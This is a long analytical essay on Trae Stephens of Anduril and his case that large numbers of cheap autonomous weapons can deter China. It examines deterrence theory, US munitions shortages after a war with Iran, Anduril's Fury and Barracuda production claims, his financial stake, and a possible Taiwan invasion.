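# Trae Stephens on deterring China and the AI arms race

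## Who Trae Stephens is and why he thinks military superiority prevents war

Trae Stephens is an American venture capitalist and the co-founder and executive chairman of Anduril Industries, a company that makes drones, missiles, sensors and the software that connects them. He argues that the United States can prevent a war with China by keeping a clear military advantage. He wants to build that advantage with large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, which carry out some or all of a mission without a person steering them. His argument relies on deterrence, which means discouraging an adversary from attacking by convincing it that it would lose more than it would gain.

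Stephens grew up in Ohio and spent part of eighth grade in Gaza, where his father did construction work on loan to the United Nations. In Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, an interview from mid-2026, he recalls wanting to be a foreign correspondent until the attacks of 11 September 2001, in his last year of high school, turned him towards government service. He studied Arabic and security at Georgetown University and went on to work for US intelligence as a computational linguist, on software for matching Arabic and Persian names, according to a Federalist Society biography, *Trae Stephens*. He then joined Palantir, a data-analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded, and in 2014 Thiel brought him into the venture firm Founders Fund. He also worked on Donald Trump's transition team after the 2016 election. Lazarus (2026), in *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense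 tech is headed for a shakeout*, reports that Stephens spent three years looking for a defence start-up worth backing and found none. In 2017 he founded one, Anduril, with Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joseph Chen.

### His stake in the policy

Stephens would profit greatly from the policy he urges. Forbes estimated in June 2025 that he owned more than 3% of Anduril, which investors then valued at just over $30 billion, and put his fortune above $1 billion. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company reached the higher valuation in October 2026, when employees sold some of their shares. A 3% stake would be worth $2.7 billion at that valuation, though later funding rounds may have diluted his share. His venture firm, Founders Fund, has invested at least $2.6 billion in Anduril, including about $624 million in the 2026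 round, according to The Information's *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril*.

Anduril's revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, so the October price is about 40 times a year's sales. Stephens told Lazarus that the underlying defence industry trades at 2 to 2.5 times revenue. Investors who pay 40 times revenue are betting that governments will move much of their weapons spending to Anduril, and Stephens has asked for roughly that. In a September 2024 panel discussion, Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, he suggested that technology companies might win half of the Pentagon's major weapons programmes within ten years if procurement worked as it should.

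Trump and his inner circle met Stephens in November 2024 to discuss transforming the military, according to Bloomberg's *Anduril’s Chair Consulted With Trump on Revamping US Military* (2024). The new administration then considered him for a senior Defense Department post, but he was not appointed. Forbes cites a single-source report that some officials worried about his investments. His large financial interest is a good reason to look especially hard at his step from "the United States must deter China" to "the United States must buy weapons like Anduril's", though it doesn't make him wrong.

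### Denial and punishment

Around 1960, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two basic ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail. For example, an army lines its border with mines and anti-tank missiles, and the neighbour concludes that its tanks will not get through. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker in return, whether or not the attack succeeds. The threat can be as mild as economic sanctions or as extreme as destroying the attacker's cities with nuclear weapons.

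Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial differ most in how easy they are to believe. A government that has threatened punishment must decide whether to carry it out after the attack, when the damage is done and retaliating may bring worse, so a rival can reasonably suspect a bluff. Denial raises less doubt because a defender that has decided to fight usually wants to stop the attack anyway. But denial is expensive. A government can threaten terrible punishment with a few dozen nuclear weapons, while denial requires enough forces in the right place for as long as the danger lasts. The price of weapons therefore matters a great deal to anyone who relies on denial.

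### The argument in his own words

Stephens made his clearest statement on deterrence near the end of the Statecraft panel. He appeared with Michael Kratsios, who was chief technology officer in the first Trump White House and now heads the White House science office. The host asked why the American military was only now learning, from Ukraine and the Middle East, that it needed "attritable" weapons, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them.

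Stephens said the United States should be able to win a war quickly, but he would much rather it had enough of an advantage to make conflict "unthinkable", because the adversary would know beforehand that it would lose badly. Nuclear weapons did this during the Cold War, when the threat to use them was credible. He thinks nobody believes that threat any more. No one in Iran, he said, expects another salvo at the United States to lead to a nuclear strike on Tehran. He therefore thinks the United States needs new methods of deterrence, yet it still spends most of its money on $15 billion aircraft carriers and $180 million fighter planes, which he thinks belong to a past era of warfare.

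Stephens does not name China in that passage, but he credits the point about deterrence to Kratsios, who had talked earlier about keeping an American edge to deter China. The only adversary whose thinking Stephens describes is Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, while China has hundreds.

Stephens had already told the journalist Kara Swisher in February 2023 what the new methods might be. In the excerpt published as Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare*, he cites the American strike in Kabul that killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, with a guided missile that carried no explosive and injured nobody else. He says such accuracy makes conventional weapons a stronger deterrent. Everyone understood how nuclear deterrence worked, he says, and if armed forces can get results on the battlefield with conventional weapons "at very low cost", they can deter an adversary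 from starting a conflict.

Stephens uses neither "denial" nor "punishment", but the two statements together amount to a proposal to lean less on nuclear punishment and more on conventional denial. This is a sensible response to the problem he sees. If a rival no longer believes in the terrible threat, offer a smaller one that it will believe. Low cost helps twice over. It lets the United States buy enough weapons to stop an attack, and it makes American resolve easier to credit, because, as he told Swisher, losing such a drone costs taxpayers less and puts nobody in harm's way. A rival might doubt that an American president would risk 5,000 sailors on a carrier and not doubt that the same president would risk 5,000 drones. (Weapons that are cheap to lose are also easier to use, an objection that Stephens meets with just-war theory, the old tradition on when and how fighting can be justified.)

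The Kabul strike is a weak example, though. Killing al-Zawahiri took good intelligence and one accurate missile, in a city whose rulers had little means of stopping a drone. Precision also helps against an army, but stopping one takes thousands of hits on an opponent that jams signals, shoots back and replaces its losses. The strike therefore gives a hostile general staff no reason to think its invasion will fail.

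Stephens also has an unusual kind of superiority in mind, one of cost and numbers as much as quality. The United States and Israel had far better aircraft and missiles than Iran, but Iran still launched its drones at Israel. By Stephens's account on the Statecraft panel, Iran did not expect all of them to get through and wanted to force an absurdly expensive defence. If he is right, a state can hold every technical advantage and still fail to deter an attacker whose goal is something other than a battlefield win.

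Stephens said in Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory* that pacifism is possible only under a government that holds a monopoly on violence. No such government stands above the United States and China, which is presumably why he looks to military strength to keep the peace between them.

### When an advantage deters

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how much work an advantage can do. It is an illustration and not Stephens's own. Suppose that a state attacks if

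p × B − C > S

where p is the chance of success as its leaders perceive it, B is the value of the prize, C is the cost of fighting, and S is the value to them of not attacking. Denial lowers p. Punishment raises C. In every case below the prize B is worth 100.

| Situation | p | C | S | p × B − C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival likes its chances | 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 20 | Attack |
| Better defences cut its chances | 0.4 | 40 | 10 | 0 | Restraint |
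| The defender threatens retaliation instead | 0.6 | 55 | 10 | 5 | Restraint |
| Better defences, but an intolerable peace | 0.4 | 40 | −10 | 0 | Attack |

Stephens's argument is about p, the rival's chance of winning. If the status quo is worth 10 to the rival (S = 10), cutting p from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the value of an attack from 20 to 0, and the rival holds back. But if S drops to −10 because the rival's leaders come to see the status quo as a slow defeat, they attack even at p = 0.4, since 0 is better than −10. Deterring them then requires a p of 0.3 or less, whereas 0.5 is low enough when S is 10. Superiority therefore deters only if the status quo stays tolerable to the rival, or if the superiority is so great that even a desperate rival sees no point in attacking.

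Japan in 1941 is the standard case. Its leaders knew American industry far outproduced their own, and several doubted they could win a long war. But the United States had cut off their oil that summer. They decided that waiting meant either running out of oil or giving up their conquests in China, so they attacked.

Arena asked Stephens whether the United States could constrain China by aiming missiles at the straits its shipping passes through. He called trade "the only real lever we have against China" and wondered whether the Chinese economy could survive without Western buyers. He was not discussing deterrence at the time, but his answer bears on S. If he is right, much of what restrains China today is the income it would lose in a war, and weapons restrain it less than he suggests elsewhere. Trade also restrains China only while it continues. An American government that cut it off early,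 to weaken China before any war, would lower S and have no trade left to threaten. Stephens expects Beijing to reduce its dependence in any case, which would weaken the restraint more slowly.

In the same interview he calls China "not a provoking nation" and retells a story from the Warring States period, which he takes from Michael Pillsbury's book *The Hundred-Year Marathon*. A vassal king assures his overlord every year that he is weak while building up his power, and reveals his ambition only once he is stronger. A fable is thin evidence about the plans of a modern government. Taken at face value, it supports Stephens's main point that military superiority prevents war, since the vassal waits as long as he is weaker. It would also mean that the United States can never let its advantage lapse, and that it will have trouble judging the size of that advantage because China is hiding its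 strength.

The word "perceived" raises another difficulty. Stephens wants an adversary to know it would lose, so the adversary must be able to see the American advantage. Satellites can count aircraft carriers, but they can't measure how well a drone's software copes with jamming. If the true p is 0.4 and the rival's leaders believe it is 0.6, they attack, and the American advantage helps win the war but fails to prevent it. An advantage that lies mostly in software therefore has to be demonstrated, and each demonstration gives the rival something to study.

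Stephens told Arena that Anduril's Ohio factory, Arsenal-1, would take another five or six years to reach full size. Suppose a rival's leaders put p at 0.6 today and expect it to fall to 0.4 by then. A build-up announced years ahead takes away their option to attack later on good terms, which was part of the value of waiting. This makes no difference to leaders who were never going to attack, but it gives undecided leaders a reason to attack early.

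### The nuclear threat

Stephens also claims that nobody believes in the nuclear threat any more. He is very likely right about Iran, and older cases support him. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although it was widely thought to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 from Britain, which had them. In both cases the attackers correctly judged that a limited attack would not bring a nuclear response. Nuclear weapons do not reliably deter limited attacks, so conventional weapons are needed to deter them.

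Nuclear weapons can still help deter war between two states that both have them. An Iranian leader considering a salvo at American forces can conclude that the United States would not deliberately destroy Tehran in return. A Chinese leader considering a war with the United States must also weigh the risk that the war could get out of hand through panic, a misread warning or one side's refusal to accept defeat. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it can deter even people who are sure that nobody would choose a nuclear war. For the rival in the earlier example, with p at 0.6, a 2% risk of a nuclear exchange in which it would lose 1,000 adds 20 to the expected loss from fighting. The value of attacking falls from 20 to zero, and the rival holds back even though the other side has added no conventional weapons.

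The same risk may also make an American president hesitate to fight a nuclear-armed China at all. A Chinese leader who counts on that hesitation will put p higher than a comparison of the two arsenals would suggest. Cheap drones reduce what the United States stands to lose in the opening weeks, but they do much less to reduce the fear that the war could turn nuclear.

Stephens told Sourcery that weapons became more lethal until the atomic bomb of 1945, after which humanity recoiled and began to return to precision. Conventional weapons did become enormously more precise, but his account omits the nuclear buildup that happened alongside this. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build hydrogen bombs hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

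They also affect who has reason to use nuclear weapons. NATO expected Soviet forces to outnumber its own in Europe, so it kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first. If China faced the conventional defeat that Stephens wants to threaten it with, it would be in a position similar to the one NATO was in. Beijing has long pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but it made that pledge in peacetime and might not keep it if it were losing a war over something it considers vital.

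## Missile stocks and cheap weapons: his case for mass production

Stephens thinks the United States has too few weapons and pays too much for each one. When a missile costs millions of dollars, the government buys few, and manufacturers that build so few never learn to make them cheaply. His usual example is the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system whose interceptor missiles can hit aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles.

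### The price of shooting down a drone

On the Statecraft panel in September 2024, Stephens compared the Patriot missile with the Shahed, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes. He said the United States paid a little over $2.25 million for each Patriot it fired and its partners about $4 million, and that crews usually fired two because they couldn't risk missing. He put the price of a Shahed at $180,000. At those prices, a partner country spends about $8 million to stop one drone, a ratio of about 44 to 1. Stephens said "we" lose this comparison, which analysts call the cost exchange, but the $8 million is what partners pay. By his figures, an American crew fires about $4.5 million worth of missiles, a ratio of about 25 to 1.

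By mid-2026 he was telling Arena that a Patriot cost $3 million and a Shahed $60,000, so two Patriots would cost 100 times as much as the drone. The lower Shahed price is easier to believe, because the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has priced LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, at $35,000 in one report and $55,000 in another. His Patriot price is probably still too low, since recent Army budgets work out to about $4 million for each of the newest interceptors.

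However, the United States rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones in the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of missile stocks after the war, though the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. American forces mostly used guns mounted on helicopters and planes, and air-to-air missiles. Some of those missiles cost about $1 million each, or 17 times Stephens's price for a Shahed, so he is right that the defence was too expensive. But cheaper defences already exist. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* reports that the Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones, made by Perennial Autonomy, at less than $10,000 each, compared with Stephens's figure of $60,000 for a Shahed.

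Stephens also told the Statecraft audience that firing $8 million of Patriots at a Shahed means losing whether or not they hit it. That can't be right, because he leaves out what the drone would have destroyed. If it has an even chance of wrecking a $500 million radar, letting it through costs $250 million on average, far more than the $8 million spent on Patriots. The relative wealth of the two sides also matters. The American economy is about seventy times the size of Iran's, so even if the United States spends $44 for every $1 Iran spends, it gives up a smaller share of its income. It would not have that advantage against China.

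His conclusion holds up better if one counts missiles instead of dollars, because a rich country can afford a bad cost exchange only until its stocks run out. Suppose the crew guarding the radar has two interceptors left and expects a ballistic missile tomorrow. If it fires both at the drone, it loses whatever the ballistic missile then destroys, since no amount of money will replace the interceptors by morning. CSIS finds no good substitute for the Patriot and two other expensive interceptor families against ballistic missiles.

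### How short the stocks are

In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire. The Pentagon has not published how many missiles it used, so every total is an estimate. Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* and TRT World's *US running low on military stockpiles* both report CSIS estimates that can be compared with what Stephens told Arena. THAAD, in the table, is an interceptor that hits ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than the Patriot can reach.

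| | Stephens, mid-2026 | CSIS estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Patriots made per year | about 685 | about 600 (CSIS) |
| Share of US Patriots fired | more than half | roughly half (TRT World) |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles fired | about 1,000 in the first few weeks | over 850 in the first month, over 1,000 by the ceasefire (CSIS) |
| Tomahawk supply per year | a few hundred made | 86 bought, on average, over the past decade (Army Times) |
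| THAAD interceptors fired | over 200 | up to 290 (Army Times) |

Stephens's figures are roughly right, and his larger errors understate the shortage. At 86 a year, the US would take almost 12 years to buy 1,000 Tomahawks. Christian Brose, Anduril's president, gives a figure of eight to ten years of production in *US must learn lessons from Ukraine, innovate faster and cheaper* (Stassis, 2026). Stephens's own figure of a "few hundred" a year would imply only three to five years.

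If crews fire Patriot interceptors in pairs, a year's output of 685 is enough for about 340 targets. CSIS's figure of 600 gives 300 targets, and since about half the output goes to allies, American forces get enough for 150. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. Other types of interceptor were used too, and a defender can ignore a missile that is going to land in the desert. Still, a year's supply for American forces would have covered less than a third of the missiles Iran fired. This matters for deterrence by denial, because a rival that does the same sum may expect the defence to thin out after a month and may plan for a long war.

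The shortage also affects allies. Stephens told Arena that Washington had told the Gulf states they would get no more Patriots for now, and he worries that they'll turn to China. CSIS describes a similar problem in Asia, where Japan has reportedly heard that its 400 Tomahawks may arrive late.

Stephens's best-known figure, and his weakest, is his claim on the Statecraft panel that the United States would run out of munitions in "eight days" of a long war with another great power. He gave no source. He may have been thinking of war games about Taiwan, since a 2023 CSIS study by Seth Jones estimated that the United States would use up its long-range anti-ship missiles in less than a week of such a war. But that estimate covers only one kind of missile, not munitions as a whole.

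In the war with Iran, American forces fired about 1,000 Tomahawks and 1,100 JASSMs, a long-range missile launched from aircraft. Even if each hit a separate target, they account for only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets. Once Iran's air defences were down, American aircraft could fly close and use guided bombs. A bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000 pounds as a $2.6 million JASSM. CSIS concludes that the United States had enough missiles to continue that war under any plausible scenario, and that the danger lies in a future war with China, whose air defences are much stronger.

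The United States is short of cheap weapons that fly far enough to keep the launching aircraft or ship out of danger, though it already owns plenty of cheap shorter-range ones. Anduril is trying to sell it the longer-range kind.

### Fury and the factory in Ohio

Stephens wants to keep the Patriot as one layer of US air defence. He told Arena that the country needs jamming and very cheap interceptors for simple threats, with Patriots kept for the hardest ones. Stassis quotes Brose similarly telling an audience that the government shouldn't stop buying "exquisite" weapons, the industry's word for very capable and costly ones made in small numbers. Stephens is more sceptical of crewed aircraft. He doubts that any mission would justify putting a pilot in the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47, which he says costs $500 million.

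His alternative is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, in which uncrewed jets fly alongside crewed fighters. Instead of dogfighting, the pilot commands the uncrewed jets and might give between two and twenty of them separate missions. They fly ahead autonomously, find the enemy and shoot before the expensive crewed aircraft comes within range. How much control the pilot keeps over each shot is a separate question.

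Anduril's entry is the Fury. The Air Force awarded production contracts to Anduril and its rival General Atomics in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Production of the Fury has been very fast for a fighter aircraft. The first one built in Ohio came off the line on 27 July, four months after production began, according to Defense News' *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (2026).

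The Fury is cheap compared with a crewed fighter, but not with a Shahed drone. Its price is classified, but Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) puts aircraft of this type at under a third of the price of an F-35, which would mean up to about $30 million. A commander might accept losing one to save a $300 million fighter and its pilot. But $30 million buys 500 Shaheds at the price Stephens gives, so nobody will use up Furys as freely as Iran uses up drones.

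Having one pilot command twenty aircraft is also still a goal. In June the Air Force gave Anduril and two other companies six months to bring their autonomy software up to the standard for first operational use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

Anduril builds the Fury at Arsenal-1, a $1 billion factory near Columbus that it plans to expand from 800,000 to 5 million square feet. When Stephens described the idea to Statecraft in 2024, he compared it to Tesla's battery factory. He said its lines should be able to "turn on a dime" from making Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to Anduril's Roadrunner interceptors to fighter planes. That would be useful in a war, because nobody knows beforehand which weapon will run out first.

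An Anduril representative called the factory "automation-free" at the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). This may help Anduril switch products, since a manager can reassign people more easily than robots. Anduril also says that 94% of the Fury's components are commercially available, and the aircraft uses a business-jet engine. The company planned to be making Furys, Roadrunners, Barracuda cruise missiles and a classified system at the factory by the end of 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026).

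Adding products one after another is easier than switching a production line between them. Switching should work well among the versions of the Barracuda, which share over 90% of their components. It is much harder to switch between an aircraft with about 5,000 listed parts and a missile with a different engine and different suppliers. Workers can't move from building Furys to building Stingers overnight unless someone has already ordered the rocket motors.

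Orders may limit Fury production before factory space does. Anduril hopes to build 150 Furys a year in Ohio, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the Air Force eventually wants 1,000 such aircraft but expects to have about 150 by the end of the decade, from both manufacturers combined. At the rate Anduril hopes to reach, the Ohio factory could build that many in one year.

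### Seven thousand Barracudas

Stephens told Arena that Anduril will produce 7,000 Barracuda-500 cruise missiles in calendar year 2027, ten times the output of Patriots or Tomahawks. He gave the figure after mentioning a purchase the Pentagon had just announced.

That purchase is much smaller. The May 2026 agreement covers at least 3,000 ground-launched Barracudas over three years, or 1,000 a year, with first deliveries in the first half of 2027, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War and Anduril sign agreement for mass production* (2026). A second agreement, in July, covers air-launched versions. Airforce Technology (2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to buy up to 8,000 missiles a year under it, but Anduril shares that maximum with other manufacturers.

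The Pentagon's budget plans for 2027 are more modest. CSIS counts 1,000 air-launched missiles requested for that year, rising to more than 5,000 for delivery in 2028. If Anduril won all 1,000 and delivered its 1,000 ground-launched missiles on time, it would have American buyers for 2,000. Exports will add some. *Latvia To Order Anduril’s Barracuda Cruise Missile For Long-Range Strike Capability* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Latvia plans to order the missile, but it would take many such orders to account for the other 5,000. Even the American numbers depend on Congress, because framework agreements like these state an intention to buy but provide no money.

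Production is harder to judge. In May, Anduril expected to reach "single-digit thousands" of Barracuda-500s by the end of 2026, according to Military Times' *US Army to receive thousands of Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in Anduril deal* (2026). By July the target had become "high single-digit thousands" a year. Both are targets for a production rate, not counts of finished missiles. To make 7,000 in 2027, the company would have to be producing at that rate from 1 January. If it starts the year at a rate of 1,000 a year and rises steadily to 7,000 by December, it will make about 4,000. A total of 1,000 to 4,000 therefore looks likelier than 7,000, which is better read as what the factories could make if somebody ordered that many.

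Even 2,000 would be an achievement. The Pentagon expects to wait 34 months for the first Tomahawk after signing a contract, while the first Barracudas are due about a year after the May agreement. Stephens told Arena that "manufacturability" was a bigger problem than price, and the difference in delivery times is the best evidence for his view.

His comparison with the Patriot, however, makes little sense. A Barracuda attacks targets on the ground or at sea and cannot stop an incoming ballistic missile, so 7,000 of them would not replenish the Patriot stocks. Anduril unveiled a more comparable product in October 2026, the Steelfin family of surface-to-air missiles, which it wants to produce at scale from common components (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril Unveils Steelfin Family Of Modular Surface-To-Air Missiles*). It has not yet shown that it can make them in large numbers.

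The Tomahawk is a fairer comparison, but it is a much bigger missile. It carries a 1,000-pound warhead about 1,000 miles, while Anduril advertises that the Barracuda-500 carries 100 pounds a little under 600 miles. 7,000 Barracudas would therefore deliver 700,000 pounds of payload, compared with a million pounds for the 1,000 Tomahawks fired at Iran. The smaller payload hardly matters against radars, parked aircraft and missile launchers, because 100 pounds is enough and more missiles can hit more targets. A bunker or a large bridge requires the Tomahawk. Whoever fires a Barracuda must also get several hundred miles closer to the target.

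The older manufacturers are also expanding production. CSIS reports a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Lockheed Martin to raise Patriot output to 2,000 a year by 2030, and one worth $22.9 billion for RTX to expand Tomahawk production. RTX plans to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year. Lockheed has also announced an interceptor that it projects will cost less than half as much as the current Patriot. If Lockheed meets its Patriot target, 7,000 Barracudas would be three and a half times Patriot output in 2030, rather than ten times.

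### The man who sells the remedy

Stephens owns part of Anduril, which sells weapons meant to relieve the shortage he describes. President Eisenhower warned in 1961 that the "military-industrial complex" could gain unwarranted influence over the government, and critics of the arms business have quoted him ever since. In a 2024 interview with WIRED, Stephens responded to the warning by pointing out that Anduril bears its own development risk.

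He has a point about how Anduril makes its money. He told Statecraft that the five largest contractors work mostly on cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays their costs plus a margin of 7 to 12%. A contractor can therefore earn more when a project runs over budget. Anduril develops products with investors' money and then tries to sell them. It put more than $40 million into a Barracuda plant in California, and its May agreement fixes unit costs for 2027 to 2029, so it loses money if the missiles cost more to make than it expected. The Pentagon said in its announcement, quoted by Breaking Defense, that several of the new suppliers will reach large-scale production without direct investment from the department.

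But Eisenhower was worried about influence over policy, and private risk makes that worry stronger. A company that has spent $1 billion on a factory before the orders arrive needs the government to keep believing in the shortage, while a company on a cost-plus contract gets paid whether or not the threat grows.

The shortage is nonetheless real. CSIS documents it independently of Stephens, although CSIS also takes donations from weapons makers, and his mistakes do not all favour his business. His claims about "eight days" and Patriots fired at drones exaggerate the problem, while his Tomahawk and THAAD figures understate it. The shortage does less to justify buying from Anduril in particular. Three other companies, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5, have joined the Pentagon's plan to buy 10,000 cheap ground-launched cruise missiles, and the cheapest drone interceptor the Army has bought in quantity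 came from yet another company.

Stephens expects such competition to fade. He told the Statecraft audience that technology markets usually produce one big winner, and that if the winner in defence was "just Anduril", investors in the other companies would lose money. Taxpayers might lose money too, because a fixed price protects the government only until the contract expires, and a sole supplier could then ask for much more.

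## Taiwan: would more and cheaper weapons deter an invasion?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people, about 100 miles off the Chinese coast. The Chinese government claims it as a province and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long refused to say whether it would fight for the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. No other dispute is as likely to bring the United States and China to war, so if cheap weapons can't deter an attack on Taiwan, most of Stephens's argument about China fails.

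### What Stephens and his colleagues have said

Stephens does not describe in his published statements how a war over Taiwan would go. He comes closest in *No Solvency, No Security* (2025), an essay for the journal American Affairs, where he writes that it is now "Beltway consensus" that China appears to be preparing to attack Taiwan by 2027. He expects a "window of maximum danger" to open in the next few years and last through the early 2030s, because the United States will be retiring many Reagan-era weapons while their replacements are still on order. He says that in most war games since the early 2020s, the United States has run out of precision munitions in "days or weeks". This estimate is easier to defend than the more specific "eight days" he gave the Statecraft audience.

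He also complains that the United States is years behind in delivering weapons to Taiwan. He says the backlog is worth one and a half aircraft carriers, or about $22 billion at the price he gives for a carrier. Some munitions that Taiwan ordered in 2015 arrived only at the end of 2024.

Most of the essay is about factories, and some of its comparisons are lopsided. Stephens writes that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, but that figure mainly reflects China's merchant shipbuilding. His other figure, that China builds 3.3 warships for every American one, is a better guide to naval strength. He also compares the billion armed drones that China could supposedly make in a year, if it converted its commercial drone industry, with the 100,000 that the United States can make today. According to published summaries, he also discussed Taiwan's chip industry and Chinese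 shipbuilding on podcasts in 2025. He talked about China at some length in the 2026 Arena interview but did not bring up Taiwan.

His colleague Palmer Luckey has been more specific. Briefly's *Palmer Luckey says Anduril has an internal 'China 27' strategy* reports that he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about an internal policy called "China 27". Under it, everything Anduril works on or invests in must assume that China will move on Taiwan sometime in 2027. Luckey admitted he might be wrong and that the attack "might be never". The date is a weak forecast but a sensible planning rule, because it stops engineers from starting on a weapon that would be ready in 2035, and Anduril still has something to sell if no attack comes.

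In 2023 Christian Brose, then Anduril's chief strategy officer, imagined an invasion fleet sailing into large numbers of anti-ship missiles, air defences and "swarms of intelligent weapons", which he said "would give China pause", according to Semafor's *The startup with a plan to defend Taiwan*. Brose was describing deterrence by denial, and more plainly than Stephens has.

### The 2027 date

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has told his armed forces to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2027. Sacks and Stares point out in *The Next Taiwan Crisis* that this doesn't mean he has decided to do it. US intelligence agencies concluded in their 2026 threat assessment that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. Stephens was therefore wrong to present an attack by 2027 as close to settled opinion.

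Yun Sun, who directs the China programme at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, finds an attack in 2027 hard to imagine. She notes in Foreign Affairs that the Communist Party holds its congress that autumn and puts stability before everything else in a congress year. She was more worried about 2026, but that year is almost over and China has not invaded.

Some analysts expect an early attack. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, lists 13 indicators and finds that 11 favour action soon. But a simple count gives every indicator the same weight, and one, such as doubt about whether China's army could get ashore, might outweigh the other 12.

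The case for preparing doesn't depend on the date, and Stephens partly recognises this. He quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, as saying that 2027 matters less the closer it gets, because those forces must be ready at any time. The date matters more for deciding what to buy. If the danger peaks in 2027, only weapons already in production will help, but if it lasts for decades, there is time to develop better ones.

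### Is China hiding its strength?

Stephens takes his view of Chinese intentions from Michael Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, the source of the fable about the vassal king. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon*, Pillsbury, a longtime government adviser on China, argues that Chinese hardliners have deceived the West into thinking China's aims are benign. The review calls the book's historical grounds "flimsy". Peter Mattis, in RealClearBooks' *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (2015), finds the evidence for hostile intentions vague. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has also criticised Pillsbury's use of evidence.

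The most telling criticism comes from Rush Doshi, who agrees with Pillsbury that China has a grand strategy to displace American power. In *The Long Game*, Doshi calls Pillsbury's claim of a secret plan dating from 1949 overstated and says that Pillsbury relies, in key places, on personal authority and anecdote. (Michael Pillsbury's website reproduces the passage.) The historian Arthur Waldron is kinder. In his review for the Naval War College, *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), he calls Pillsbury's book "popular, not academic" but "by and large accurate".

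Stephens's own essay fits the fable badly. He writes that Xi's generals boast of a military built to "win future wars", but the vassal in the fable never boasted until he was the stronger king. If the fable were a reliable guide, the boasting would mean that China believes it has already overtaken the United States, and it should have acted by now. Since it hasn't, either the boasts are for show or something besides weakness is holding it back.

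This affects how long deterrence can last. If Stephens is right about China, the United States must stay ahead indefinitely of a country launching more than three times as many warships. If Chinese leaders also care about other things, such as whether Taiwan declares independence, Washington can give them reasons to prefer peace, which means raising S in the earlier model as well as lowering p. Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, proposes something like this. He told The Diplomat that the United States should keep its One China policy, under which it has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, while privately warning Beijing that each act of coercion will lead to closer American ties with the island.

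### Stopping the fleet

In 2024 Paparo told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". As soon as a Chinese fleet set out, the United States would send thousands of aerial drones, uncrewed boats and uncrewed submarines into its path. Paparo wanted them to delay the invasion for about a month while heavier forces arrived. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was meant to supply some of the drones.

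Cheap weapons are unusually well suited to stopping an invasion of Taiwan. To land an army of any size, China would have to carry it across open water in large, slow ships. The defenders could stop it by crippling enough of those ships, even without controlling the strait. China can build far more drones than the United States, but drones can't replace the ships it needs to land troops.

A rough calculation shows how many missiles this might take. If China sends 200 transports and landing ships, and the invasion fails if half of them are lost, the defenders must cripple 100 ships. Ukraine sank the Russian cruiser Moskva in 2022 with two missiles whose warheads weighed about 330 pounds each, so crippling a transport might take four of Anduril's Barracudas, which carry 100-pound warheads. The defenders would then need 400 hits. If one missile in five gets through, they need 2,000 missiles,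 roughly what American buyers might receive in 2027. If one in ten gets through, they need 4,000. Stephens therefore has the right order of magnitude, but the number needed depends mostly on the hit rate, and no one has tested these missiles against a Chinese fleet with its escorts, jammers and decoys.

The missiles also have to be launched within range of the strait. Barracudas can reach it from Okinawa in Japan or from the northern Philippines, but not from Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, about 1,700 miles from Taipei. Unless aircraft or ships carry the missiles closer, the United States can use them only if Japan or the Philippines allows launches from its territory and accepts the risk of Chinese retaliation.

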